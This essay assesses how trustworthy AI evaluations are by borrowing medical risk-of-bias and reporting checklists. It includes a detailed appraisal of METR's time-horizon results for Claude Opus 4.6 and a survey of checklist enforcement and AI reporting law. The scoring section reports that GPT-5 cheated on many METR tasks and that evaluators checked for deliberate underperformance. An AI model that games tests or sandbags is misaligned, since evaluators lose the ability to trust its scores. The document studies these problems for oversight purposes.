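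A shorter form would save time but would not fix this. The six-question short form still rated 95% of the 556 cardiovascular models at high risk of bias. Using it first, and the full PROBAST only for the other 29 models, would take about 168 hours, compared with up to 556 hours for full assessments of them all. AI appraisers will need similar savings, because one RoB 2 team needed about 47 minutes of staff time per result, which would come to 31 hours for a model report with 40 results. However, some of the short form's questions, such as the one about screening predictors, have no equivalent in an AI evaluation.

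Another option is to add a middle category between low and high. Tomlinson and colleagues found that users of both PROBAST and QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic accuracy, had asked for one. But more categories do not guarantee a more informative tool. ROBINS-I, a tool for non-randomised studies of treatments, has four levels of risk, and one team that evaluated it still found the overall categories crude.

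Extra categories also create more ways to disagree. *Agreement testing of AMSTAR-PF, a tool for quality appraisal of systematic reviews* reports agreement of 0.46 on Gwet's scale between raters choosing among four overall grades. Within pairs of raters, 60.7% of ratings were identical, and 94.6% of the overall grades were identical or one grade apart. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people picking grades uniformly at random would be within one grade of each other 62.5% of the time.

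For AI evaluations, it may be better to base the grades on how much a flaw could affect the claim. An evaluation would be at low risk if its flaws could hardly move the score, at moderate risk if they could move it noticeably without changing the conclusion, and at high risk if they could reverse the conclusion. Estimating the size of the error would be difficult, but a grader that misjudges one task in 100 would no longer get the same label as a benchmark on which an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

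### BenchRisk's register of failures

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses numerical scores. Its system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who rely on it, along with 196 precautions. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1. Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood, and a benchmark earns points for how much its precautions reduce that risk.

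For example, a benchmark is easier to exploit if developers can run it as often as they like. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, limits testing on demand, which the team estimates reduces the likelihood by 0.7. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such limit and earns nothing. The team scored 26 benchmarks in this way and scaled the totals from 0 to 100 on five dimensions. Five of the benchmarks show how the results vary:

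| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 | 51 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 | 44 |
| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 | 4 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 | 5 |
| BIG-bench | 22 | 46 | 24 | 43 | 39 | 35 | 22 |

WinoGrande scores well above BIG-bench on the mean but well below it on the lowest score. PROBAST's rule is closer to using the lowest score. BenchRisk would also be harsh by that standard, since its team found significant risk in at least one dimension of every benchmark. The mean separates the benchmarks better, but it lets clear documentation compensate for incorrect scoring. Many medical methodologists avoid total scores. The LATITUDES Network, which maintains a library of risk-of-bias tools, does not accept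 tools with summary numerical scores as key tools.

BenchRisk's scores also cover more than risk of bias. Poor longevity means that a benchmark's results are likely to become less reliable over time, but a result from its first week can still be right. And because BenchRisk rates benchmarks rather than individual results, a result gets the same score whether the evaluators ran the model once or picked the best of 20 runs.

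The severities and reductions are expert estimates, so the numbers look more precise than they are. Five of the researchers separately checked one benchmark against the 196 precautions, and all five agreed on 117 of them, for a kappa of 0.53. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between their scores and those of BetterBench, an earlier system for assessing benchmarks, and argue that the two measure different things. They also compared longevity scores with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on ARC-AGI-Private, which has a high longevity score, but they say seven benchmarks are far too few to support a conclusion.

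BenchRisk describes a plan to let benchmark authors score their own work without providing evidence, because they know details that outsiders can't see. This would make scores easier to collect, but readers would have less reason to trust them. The highest-scoring benchmark, AILuminate, already shares at least one author with BenchRisk.

### A validation study for AI evaluations

AI still lacks a study in which researchers rate evaluations first and then measure how far the scores shift on an independent retest. Organisations sometimes report different scores for the same model, but those differences can't replace such a study, because nobody rated the evaluations in advance and the test conditions may have differed.

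The researchers could start with a random sample of results published by developers and outside evaluators, including results from exams, agent tasks and safety tests. Two assessors from different organisations would rate each result without knowing of any retest. They would also record whether they expected the score to be too high or too low, and by roughly how much.

A separate team, unaware of the ratings, would then test the same model version under the reported conditions, using new tasks of the same kind and carefully checked grading. Reusing the original tasks and grader would reproduce any leaks and grading errors, so a bad evaluation could look reliable. The new tasks might be harder, so the team should also give both sets to an older model that could not have trained on either. Developers would have to keep old model versions available and share any prompts they had withheld.

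The percentage-change formula needs only a small adjustment, which is to replace 0.5 with the chance score. On four-option questions chance is 25%, so a fall from 85% to 73% is a loss of 12 of the 60 points above chance, or 20%. The main analysis should use the absolute size of the shift, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out in a simple average. The researchers could separately check whether the assessors had predicted the right direction.

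Some movement in scores is due to chance. If a model's true score is 80%, two sound evaluations using different sets of 500 tasks will differ by about two points on average, or by about 4.5 points with 100 tasks each. Unless the researchers allow for this, they will mistake small tests for biased ones.

The study would also have to be large. If shifts have a standard deviation of eight points, the researchers would need about 16 × 8²/4² = 64 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference between the average shifts of low-risk and high-risk evaluations. They would need more if many of the evaluations used the same benchmark. If only one evaluation in 20 were rated low-risk, the assessors would have to appraise about 1,280 to find 64. A graded rating would require far fewer appraisals, because the researchers could compare evaluations across the whole range.

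They should also test each question separately. If scores hold up equally well whatever the answer to a question, assessors could probably leave that question out of a short form. The cardiovascular team had to choose its six questions by expert opinion, and this study would provide a better basis.

Retesting cannot reveal every flaw. If a coding benchmark mainly tests knowledge of syntax, new questions of the same kind will produce much the same score, but that score will still be poor evidence that a model can maintain a large program. To test ratings of construct validity, the researchers would need to compare scores with how well the same models do the actual work. That would be slow and expensive, so they might do it for only a small part of the sample.

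## An appraisal of METR's time-horizon measurements

METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a software task can be before an AI model usually fails at it, and calls this length the model's time horizon. The measurement suits a full appraisal because METR publishes its data and code, and outsiders have already checked some of the work. METR also estimates the horizon with logistic regression, a common type of clinical prediction model, so some of the medical questions apply without rewording.

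The results have been influential. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's critique *Against the METR graph*.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold per year.

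### Reading a horizon off the curve

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that version 1.1 of the test, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR times skilled contractors on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's human time, t. It then runs each AI model six times on every task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and fits a curve to that model's results:

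p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here p is the model's probability of success and β measures how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon.

GPT-5 makes a convenient example. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for it as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. With t in minutes, those two points imply the curve

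log-odds of success = 4.01 − 0.565 log₂ t

At 50% success the log-odds are zero, so log₂ t = 4.01/0.565 = 7.10 and t = 2^7.10 = 137 minutes. On the same curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

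A two-hour horizon means that a model is expected to succeed about 50% of the time on average across two-hour tasks, but its success rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours refer to how long people take, and models usually finish several times faster.

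METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. It redraws families, tasks and runs at random many times, refits the curve each time, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the horizons. To estimate the doubling time, it fits a straight line to log₂ h against the release dates of the leading models. If the line rises by s doublings a month, the doubling time is 1/s months.

### The claim and the disclosure

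PROBAST calls for a separate assessment of each result, so an appraiser has to choose one. Claude Opus 4.6 is a good choice, because METR tested it on version 1.1, which outsiders have reanalysed, and because its horizon was near the limit of what that version could measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate and its interval, which lead to this claim:

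In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, had a 50% chance of completing a self-contained software task that would take a skilled newcomer about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours).

METR compares its contractors to new hires or freelancers because they don't know the project as a regular employee would. It says its human times are therefore probably longer than an experienced insider would need.

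Many readers interpret the measurements much more broadly. Transformer describes people sharing the chart with the implication that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

METR discloses far more than most of the evaluators in the audit by Reuel and colleagues. It publishes raw results, analysis code and a dated list of updates that includes a correction. It also names some recent models it hasn't measured. But METR's methods page mentions limits on tokens and time without giving figures, and some tasks are private, so readers can't inspect them.

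### Tasks and test conditions

The answers below use the adapted questions from the two sections on judging, and they apply only to the claim about Opus 4.6.

| Question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Suitable source of tasks? | Probably yes | METR wrote the tasks for this purpose and "designed [them] to be self-contained and well-specified" |
| 1.2 Comparison included? | Yes | Contractors attempted most of the same tasks |
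| 1.3 Tasks represent the work in the claim? | No information | METR built the tasks by hand, and nobody has a list of all such work to compare them with |
| New: tasks require the ability in the claim? | Probably yes | Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts AI success well over most of the range |
| 2.1 Suitable conditions for every model? | Probably yes | METR chooses the surrounding software to suit each model |
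| 2.2 Tasks presented as in real use? | Yes | People and models generally get the same instructions, as a freelancer would |
| 2.3 Answers kept out of the instructions? | No information | METR's methods page doesn't discuss this |
| 2.4 Aids also available in use? | Probably yes | The software METR can choose includes Claude Code and Codex, which customers use too |
| New: enough elicitation? | Probably yes | METR adjusts the setup on separate tasks and checks whether the model had enough tokens |

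The risk of bias is low for test conditions and unclear for tasks. METR chose tasks that a program can score, and those may be unusually easy for AI, although it could hardly have drawn a random sample of 12-hour software tasks.

Applicability is a bigger problem. An employer who wants to know whether Opus 4.6 could do a programmer's job should rate this concern as high, because METR's tasks come with complete instructions and don't involve colleagues. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. The method may also work poorly in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR in which how long a task takes humans was only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos, and a later study that found a similar result across a broad range of paid work.

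METR has responded to this criticism by adding tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The human times

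None of the adapted questions covers how METR measured human time. Two of PROBAST+AI's original questions on predictors apply directly if the appraiser treats human time as a predictor, because human time (t) plays the same role in the fitted curve as age or blood pressure does in a risk model.

| Original question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Predictors measured alike for everyone? | No | For 29% of tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found no valid timings, and METR used an expert's figure |
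| 2.3 Predictors assessed without knowledge of the outcome? | No information | METR doesn't say whether those experts knew how AI models had done on the tasks |

The 29% comes to about 66 tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, says long tasks are more likely to have guessed times, so the guesses affect Opus 4.6's result more than GPT-5's. The question about prior knowledge matters because someone who has watched a model finish a task easily may guess that a person would finish it quickly too.

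METR's timings also rest on little data, about four attempts per task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR's analysis treats each human time as if it were known exactly. Allowing for the uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between contractors would have a much larger effect, multiplying or dividing every horizon by 2.3.

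The risk of bias here is high, although nobody knows which way the guessed times err.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

| Question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Does a pass mean the model did the task? | Probably no | METR found that AI performance "drops substantially" when assessors judge the work as a whole |
| 3.2 Same scoring rules throughout? | Yes | The same program scores people and models on a given task |
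| 3.3 Graders unaware of which model did the work? | No information | Human reviewers make the final decision on suspected cheating, and METR doesn't say whether they know the model |

METR takes cheating seriously. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. It also found that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

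But a model can pass every test without cheating and still produce unusable work, for example because the work is badly documented or breaks another part of the program. The risk of bias in scoring is therefore high, and the horizon is probably too long if "complete" means producing work that an employer would accept.

Other evidence suggests a gap between test scores and usable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. That standard is demanding, though, and the tasks differed from METR's.

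*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most dramatic comparison. At 80% success, it puts METR-style horizons at 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own internal work and 41 times the horizon in Google's. These ratios don't test METR's measurements directly, because Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index.

Some of the gap could also come from real requests that nobody could fulfil. Suppose a tenth of requests are impossible. A model then needs to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which on the GPT-5 curve would reduce the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 11. That is a factor of about 2.3, far less than 33. Even if Naam's ratios are several times too high, they are a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job that a model can take over.

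### The analysis

| Question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 4.5 No leaks into training? | Probably yes | METR uses private tasks and requires hosts of open models not to keep its data |
| 4.2 Enough independent tasks? | No | "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite" |
| 4.3 Missing and censored data handled well? | No | METR averages only the contractors' successful attempts |
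| 4.4 Realistic mix of cases? | Not applicable | The curve estimates success at each task length, so the mix of lengths matters less than it would for an average score |
| 4.6 Setup chosen without the reported tasks? | Yes | METR uses a small "dev set" for this and a separate test set for the results |
| 4.7 Suitable measure? | Probably yes | For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian get nearly the same curve with a more flexible method |
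| New: all runs reported? | Probably yes | METR makes six runs per task and has a policy of publishing any estimate it can stand behind for a public model |

Question 4.2 is about imprecision more than bias. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that version 1.1 increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That is still only about one task in seven. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the current rate. Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

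Six runs per task don't help much. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model either passed or failed all its attempts at a task 83% of the time. The standard curve would have predicted about 60% if the runs had been independent.

METR addressed the shortage by adding new, harder tasks in the November report, which allow it to measure longer horizons. These tasks are expensive to produce, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. An appraiser of the 27-hour result should therefore start with the report's appendix on estimating difficulty and timing people.

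A less obvious problem, which falls under question 4.3, is that METR's method leaves out people who give up when it calculates how long a task takes humans. Suppose three contractors finish a task in 4, 6 and 9 hours, and a fourth gives up after 12. The method records a human time of 6 hours, the geometric mean of the first three. But the fourth person would have needed more than 12 hours, so the geometric mean for all four is at least 7.1. The fourth attempt is a censored observation, and medical statisticians have standard methods for these, including the Cox model.

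ErnestScribbler estimates that accounting for failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. For Opus 4.6, the horizon would be 15 to 18 hours instead of 12. The analysis therefore has a high risk of bias, and in this case the published horizon is too short.

### The doubling time

The trend needs a separate appraisal, because many errors that affect a horizon have no effect on how fast horizons grow. If every human time were wrong by the same factor c, then

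log₂(ch) = log₂ c + log₂ h

Every point on the chart would move up or down by the same amount, and the slope of the line would not change. This helps explain why the doubling time changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler varied the human times in many ways.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose horizons seem to rise from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings. If the contractors METR used for the longest tasks were twice as fast as average, the 16-hour tasks would take an average contractor 32 hours. The horizon would then have doubled five times, and progress would be faster than METR reported. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

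If new tasks are easier or harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, changing the tasks can also look like a change in the rate of progress. When METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 with more tasks and new testing software, most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. But METR had not retested models from before 2023, so it combined their old scores with the new scores and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. Readers should look for a similar comparison before attributing the whole difference between 196 days and 3.6 months to faster progress.

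A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in ability, either. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, the way each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

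A reanalysis replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and tested it on task families left out of the fitting. The curve had better point estimates on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizon estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The recent part of the trend is less affected, but the reanalysis warns that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch, or a steep one.

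The doubling time on METR's own tasks therefore looks fairly solid, but it is less certain that the same rate applies to useful work. Naam argues that it doesn't, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than one would expect from extrapolating METR's chart.

### Ratings

| Domain | Risk of bias, Opus 4.6 | Likely error in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Unclear | Unknown |
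| Test conditions | Low | Small |
| Human times | High | Unknown |
| Scoring | High | Too long |
| Analysis | High | Too short |
| Overall | High | Unknown |

Most of the evidence for these ratings comes from METR itself, which had already reported that it has too few long tasks, that it guessed some of the human times, and that models do worse when people judge their work as a whole. An evaluator that had the same faults but disclosed less could have been rated "unclear" in most domains, so comparing evaluators by these ratings would penalise METR for disclosing its faults.

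The procedure did add a few things. METR had warned that its human times were probably too long, and answering the question on censored data revealed a reason they may be too short, though ErnestScribbler had found that problem without PROBAST. The two questions about prior knowledge, one about the experts who estimated human times and one about the reviewers of suspected cheating, seem to be new. METR could probably answer both in a few sentences.

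The procedure also missed important problems. No question would have led an appraiser to the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which Nguyen and Fithian found only by reanalysing the data. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in March that an appraiser could have found only by checking the code. The mistake was in regularisation, a technique for restraining a fitted curve, and fixing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The questions also don't cover trends, because PROBAST+AI is for judging one performance estimate at a time.

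The ratings depended heavily on the assessor's judgement. Ten of the 22 answers were "probably yes" or "probably no". The scoring domain would be at low risk if the claim were that Opus 4.6 could "pass the tests for" these tasks instead of "complete" them. Another assessor might decide that an error of 28–47% hardly matters when the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and rate the analysis as low risk too. An assessor who also trusted the experts' time estimates and accepted METR's hand-built tasks as a fair selection could then rate the whole evaluation as low risk on the same evidence.

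## Getting reporting checklists followed

A checklist improves a report only if its authors add what was missing. Medical researchers have measured how often authors do this and have tested ways to persuade them in several trials. Most of that work took place at journals, where an editor can hold up a paper until its authors fix it. AI developers publish model reports on their own websites, so anyone who wants fuller reports needs another way to press developers for them.

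### Reporting before and after TRIPOD

*Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus, Damen and colleagues, 2018) measured how completely studies were reported before the first TRIPOD checklist came out in January 2015. It assessed 146 papers published shortly before then in leading journals across 37 medical fields. The median paper fully reported 44% of the items that applied to it. Authors gave an overall interpretation of their results 96% of the time, but they reported the complete formula for only 17% of the models, and a doctor can't calculate a patient's risk without it.

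The scoring was strict. One item asks for the dates when recruitment began and ended and when follow-up ended, and a paper that gave only two of the three got no credit. Authors may therefore have reported at least half of the facts even with a score of 44%.

*TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) compared 32 papers from 2012–2014 with 38 from 2016–2017, all from seven top general medical journals. Papers reported 74% of checklist items before TRIPOD and 76% after (95% confidence interval for the change, −4 to +7 points). Reporting improved on 16 items and got worse on 17. Papers that cited TRIPOD were no more complete than those that didn't.

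Papers in journals that required the checklist also did no better, but that comparison is weak because the researchers looked up each journal's rules while writing their own article, and some rules may have been newer than the papers.

Methods did improve in a few dozen papers from very selective journals. The share that measured calibration rose from 66% to 87%, and the share that used multiple imputation for missing data rose from 38% to 50%. TRIPOD may have helped, since advice on methods was published alongside it. But risk-of-bias ratings for prediction models in general hardly changed.

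Two years is a short time for a new standard to spread, but longer comparisons aren't much more encouraging. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* reports median adherence of 43.9% for 2011–2015 and 46.7% for 2016–2020. In *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, Singh (2025) checked 522 abstracts on AI models in orthopaedics from the 18 months before and after TRIPOD+AI. The share with a confidence interval or similar measure fell from 18.7% to 16.6%. Singh scored all the abstracts alone and did not read the full papers. Many of the later studies must also have been under way before TRIPOD+AI existed.

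Reporting in machine-learning studies started out similarly poor. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, scored the same 152 studies they had earlier rated for risk of bias. The median study reported 38.7% of TRIPOD items, and only 19 of the 152 fully described how the model's performance was assessed. Just five reported following TRIPOD. Some items suited these studies badly, which is one reason for the later AI version, but that doesn't excuse omitting the sample size or leaving the outcome undefined.

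### A common way of scoring

Percentages from different reviews are hard to compare because reviewers may mark the same items differently. *Machine Learning–Based Prognostic Models for Functional Outcomes in Spinal Cord Injury*, a review of 19 studies, found median adherence of 74.2%, nearly twice the figure for machine-learning studies in general. Its reviewers gave full marks for titles and abstracts to 14 of the 19 studies, whereas Heus and colleagues had found complete titles for 5% of models and complete abstracts for 2%. The spinal-injury reviewers noted that only a minority of abstracts mentioned predictors, which TRIPOD requires, so they probably marked more generously than Heus and colleagues.

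*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (De Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring tool that should reduce this problem. The tool divides the checklist into 37 main items and 136 smaller elements, with separate forms for papers that develop a model, evaluate one, or do both. It applies some of the scoring rules automatically, so two teams that enter the same answers should get the same total, though they can still disagree about whether a vague sentence counts as an answer.

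Reviewers of AI model reports would need something similar before they could say whether the reports are improving. STREAM's scoring rules are a start, but so far mainly their own authors have applied them.

### Endorsement

The mildest thing a journal can do is recommend a checklist in its instructions to authors. The best-studied example is CONSORT, which covers randomised trials. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better than other journals on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, and the difference was statistically significant for five. Their papers were 81% more likely to explain how the researchers had concealed upcoming treatment assignments from the people enrolling patients.

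None of the 50 evaluations was itself a randomised experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may publish fuller papers anyway because they have better editors, stricter reviewers or more experienced authors. Four of the five people who wrote the summary also had roles in the CONSORT group.

"Endorsement" could mean anything from publishing a supportive editorial to requiring a completed form, and the reviewers couldn't find out which journals checked compliance. *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals* reports that in 2014, 106 of 168 leading journals mentioned CONSORT in their instructions, but only 38 required a completed checklist.

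Results for ARRIVE, a checklist for animal research, are less favorable. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* compared journals that supported the checklist with journals that didn't, and found no significant difference in fully reported items in 2015, five years after the checklist's launch.

### A compulsory form that nobody read

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a stronger policy at *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal. The trial randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research to normal handling or to an email telling the authors that their paper couldn't proceed without a completed ARRIVE checklist. Authors had to give the page where they addressed each item. The journal never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and it let papers proceed if their authors ignored two requests.

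Most authors did as the email asked, and 301 of the 332 accepted papers in that group came with a form. Yet the median paper reported only 39.5% of the relevant sub-items, compared with 36.8% in the control group, and no paper in either group reported them all. Only one of the 38 sub-items clearly improved. The share of papers describing how the animals were kept, including their food and lighting, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Laboratories already have these details, so they were probably the easiest to add.

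Four items matter most for judging bias in animal studies: randomisation, blinding, sample size calculations and excluded animals. In the trial, five of 340 control papers reported all four, compared with three of 332 in the checklist group. The checklist may have improved reporting of randomisation, since 41.5% of papers in the checklist group reported whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, compared with 29.1% of controls. However, the team hadn't planned that analysis and didn't formally test the difference.

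The form also had a cost. The median manuscript took 13 days to reach an academic editor instead of nine.

### Why the Nature journals did better

In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring a checklist from authors in the life sciences. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares their papers from before and after the change with similar papers in other journals. Before the change, none of 203 Nature papers on animal research reported every relevant item of the same four. Afterwards, 31 of 181 (17%) did. In the other journals, one of 164 did before the change and one of 189 did after.

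The matched papers make it unlikely that reporting was simply improving everywhere, although this wasn't a randomised trial. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* found a similar pattern when comparing *Nature* with *Cell*, a rival journal with no such checklist. Even so, five out of six *Nature* papers left out at least one of the four items.

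The *Nature* checklist had ten items, and authors completed it while revising their papers, when they were close to publication and had strong reason to take a request seriously. The ARRIVE form was much longer, and authors received it at submission, before they knew whether the journal would want the paper.

Timing probably isn't the whole explanation. *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* describes a randomised trial in which authors also received their checklist at revision and had to return it to the editor. The trial, in 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but didn't otherwise enforce it, did not show a benefit. The studies' results may differ because of how seriously editors took the form, which none of them measured.

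### Checking the paper

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested what happens when somebody reads the checklist that authors submit. They took 24 reports of randomised trials submitted to *BMJ Open*, each with a completed CONSORT checklist. Even so, the manuscripts adequately reported only four or five of eight core items on average.

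For 12 of the manuscripts, Blanco used the authors' checklist to find where the paper dealt with each item, then listed what was missing. In a typical request, Blanco asked the authors to state who was blinded, since "double-blind" doesn't specify this, and gave an example of a good sentence. The editor sent this list to the authors with the peer reviews. After revision, these papers scored an average of 7.01 out of 8, compared with 5.68 for the others. After adjusting for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58).

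The trial was small and took place at one journal, with one unusually well-qualified checker. The journal rejected six of the manuscripts, three from each group, so they had no revised version to score. The researchers scored each one by subtracting its starting score from eight, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is a success for the journal. A rejected paper that began with two adequate items therefore counted as having six. That is an odd way to measure completeness, and the result would be more convincing if it came from a larger trial that didn't need this method.

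The checking took 87 minutes per paper. A quicker approach is to ask the peer reviewers to check. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials in which reviewers got an email listing ten important items to check. The 243 published trial reports adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they didn't. For 178 published trial protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was significant, and the confidence intervals rule out gains of more than about eight percentage points.

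Peer reviewers are busy volunteers who may care more about whether a study is interesting than whether its reporting is complete. Blanco's only job was to check the reporting, and the editor sent the authors a letter listing the exact sentences they needed to add.

Helping authors earlier might work too, but the evidence is limited. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave half of 130 researchers a writing template with the checklist items built in. Only 37 sent back a manuscript. Those with the template reported 57% of items and those without it reported 50%. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the trial was too small to show that templates don't work.

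### What AI has in place of editors

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers submitted without its checklist, which covers matters such as limitations, experimental details and error bars. Reviewers can see the answers, but a "no" isn't in itself a reason to reject a paper. Speich and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed dealt with statistical uncertainty, although that review covered several conferences, not just NeurIPS.

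Laws, voluntary commitments and professional standards apply to model reports, which don't go through a conference. The laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, which has a Code of Practice that developers can follow to show compliance. US companies have made commitments to the White House. Outside evaluators have AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and guidance from the AAIMES Network of government AI institutes.

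| Arrangement | What it covers | Who gets the information | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessments, evaluation methods and results, safeguards | The European Commission's AI Office; sometimes a public summary | The AI Office | Under the AI Act, fines and limits on market access |
| SB 53 | Safety framework; a summary of risk assessments for each new model | The public; serious incidents go to a state office | The state attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
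| RAISE Act | Safety framework; serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Internal safety controls | Each company's auditor | Outside auditors | No legal penalty, since the commitments are voluntary |
| AEF-1 | The evaluator's access, funding, methods and results | Readers of the evaluator's report | The evaluator itself | No stated penalty |
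| AAIMES guidance | How to choose, run and document automated tests | Clients and readers | Nobody in particular | Nothing |

### The EU's model reports

The Code has the most extensive reporting requirements. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, including at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Even one example question per test would have improved on the public reports from spring 2025 that Reed and colleagues scored. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the Code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These requirements go beyond disclosure to the quality of the evaluation itself, which is closer to what a risk-of-bias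 tool assesses.

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that hasn't signed the Code still has to comply with the Act in some other way.

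The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. An outside appraiser may therefore be no better off than before. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act sets out broad risks for developers to assess without specifying which evaluations would provide meaningful evidence about them. Developers typically choose the evaluations internally.

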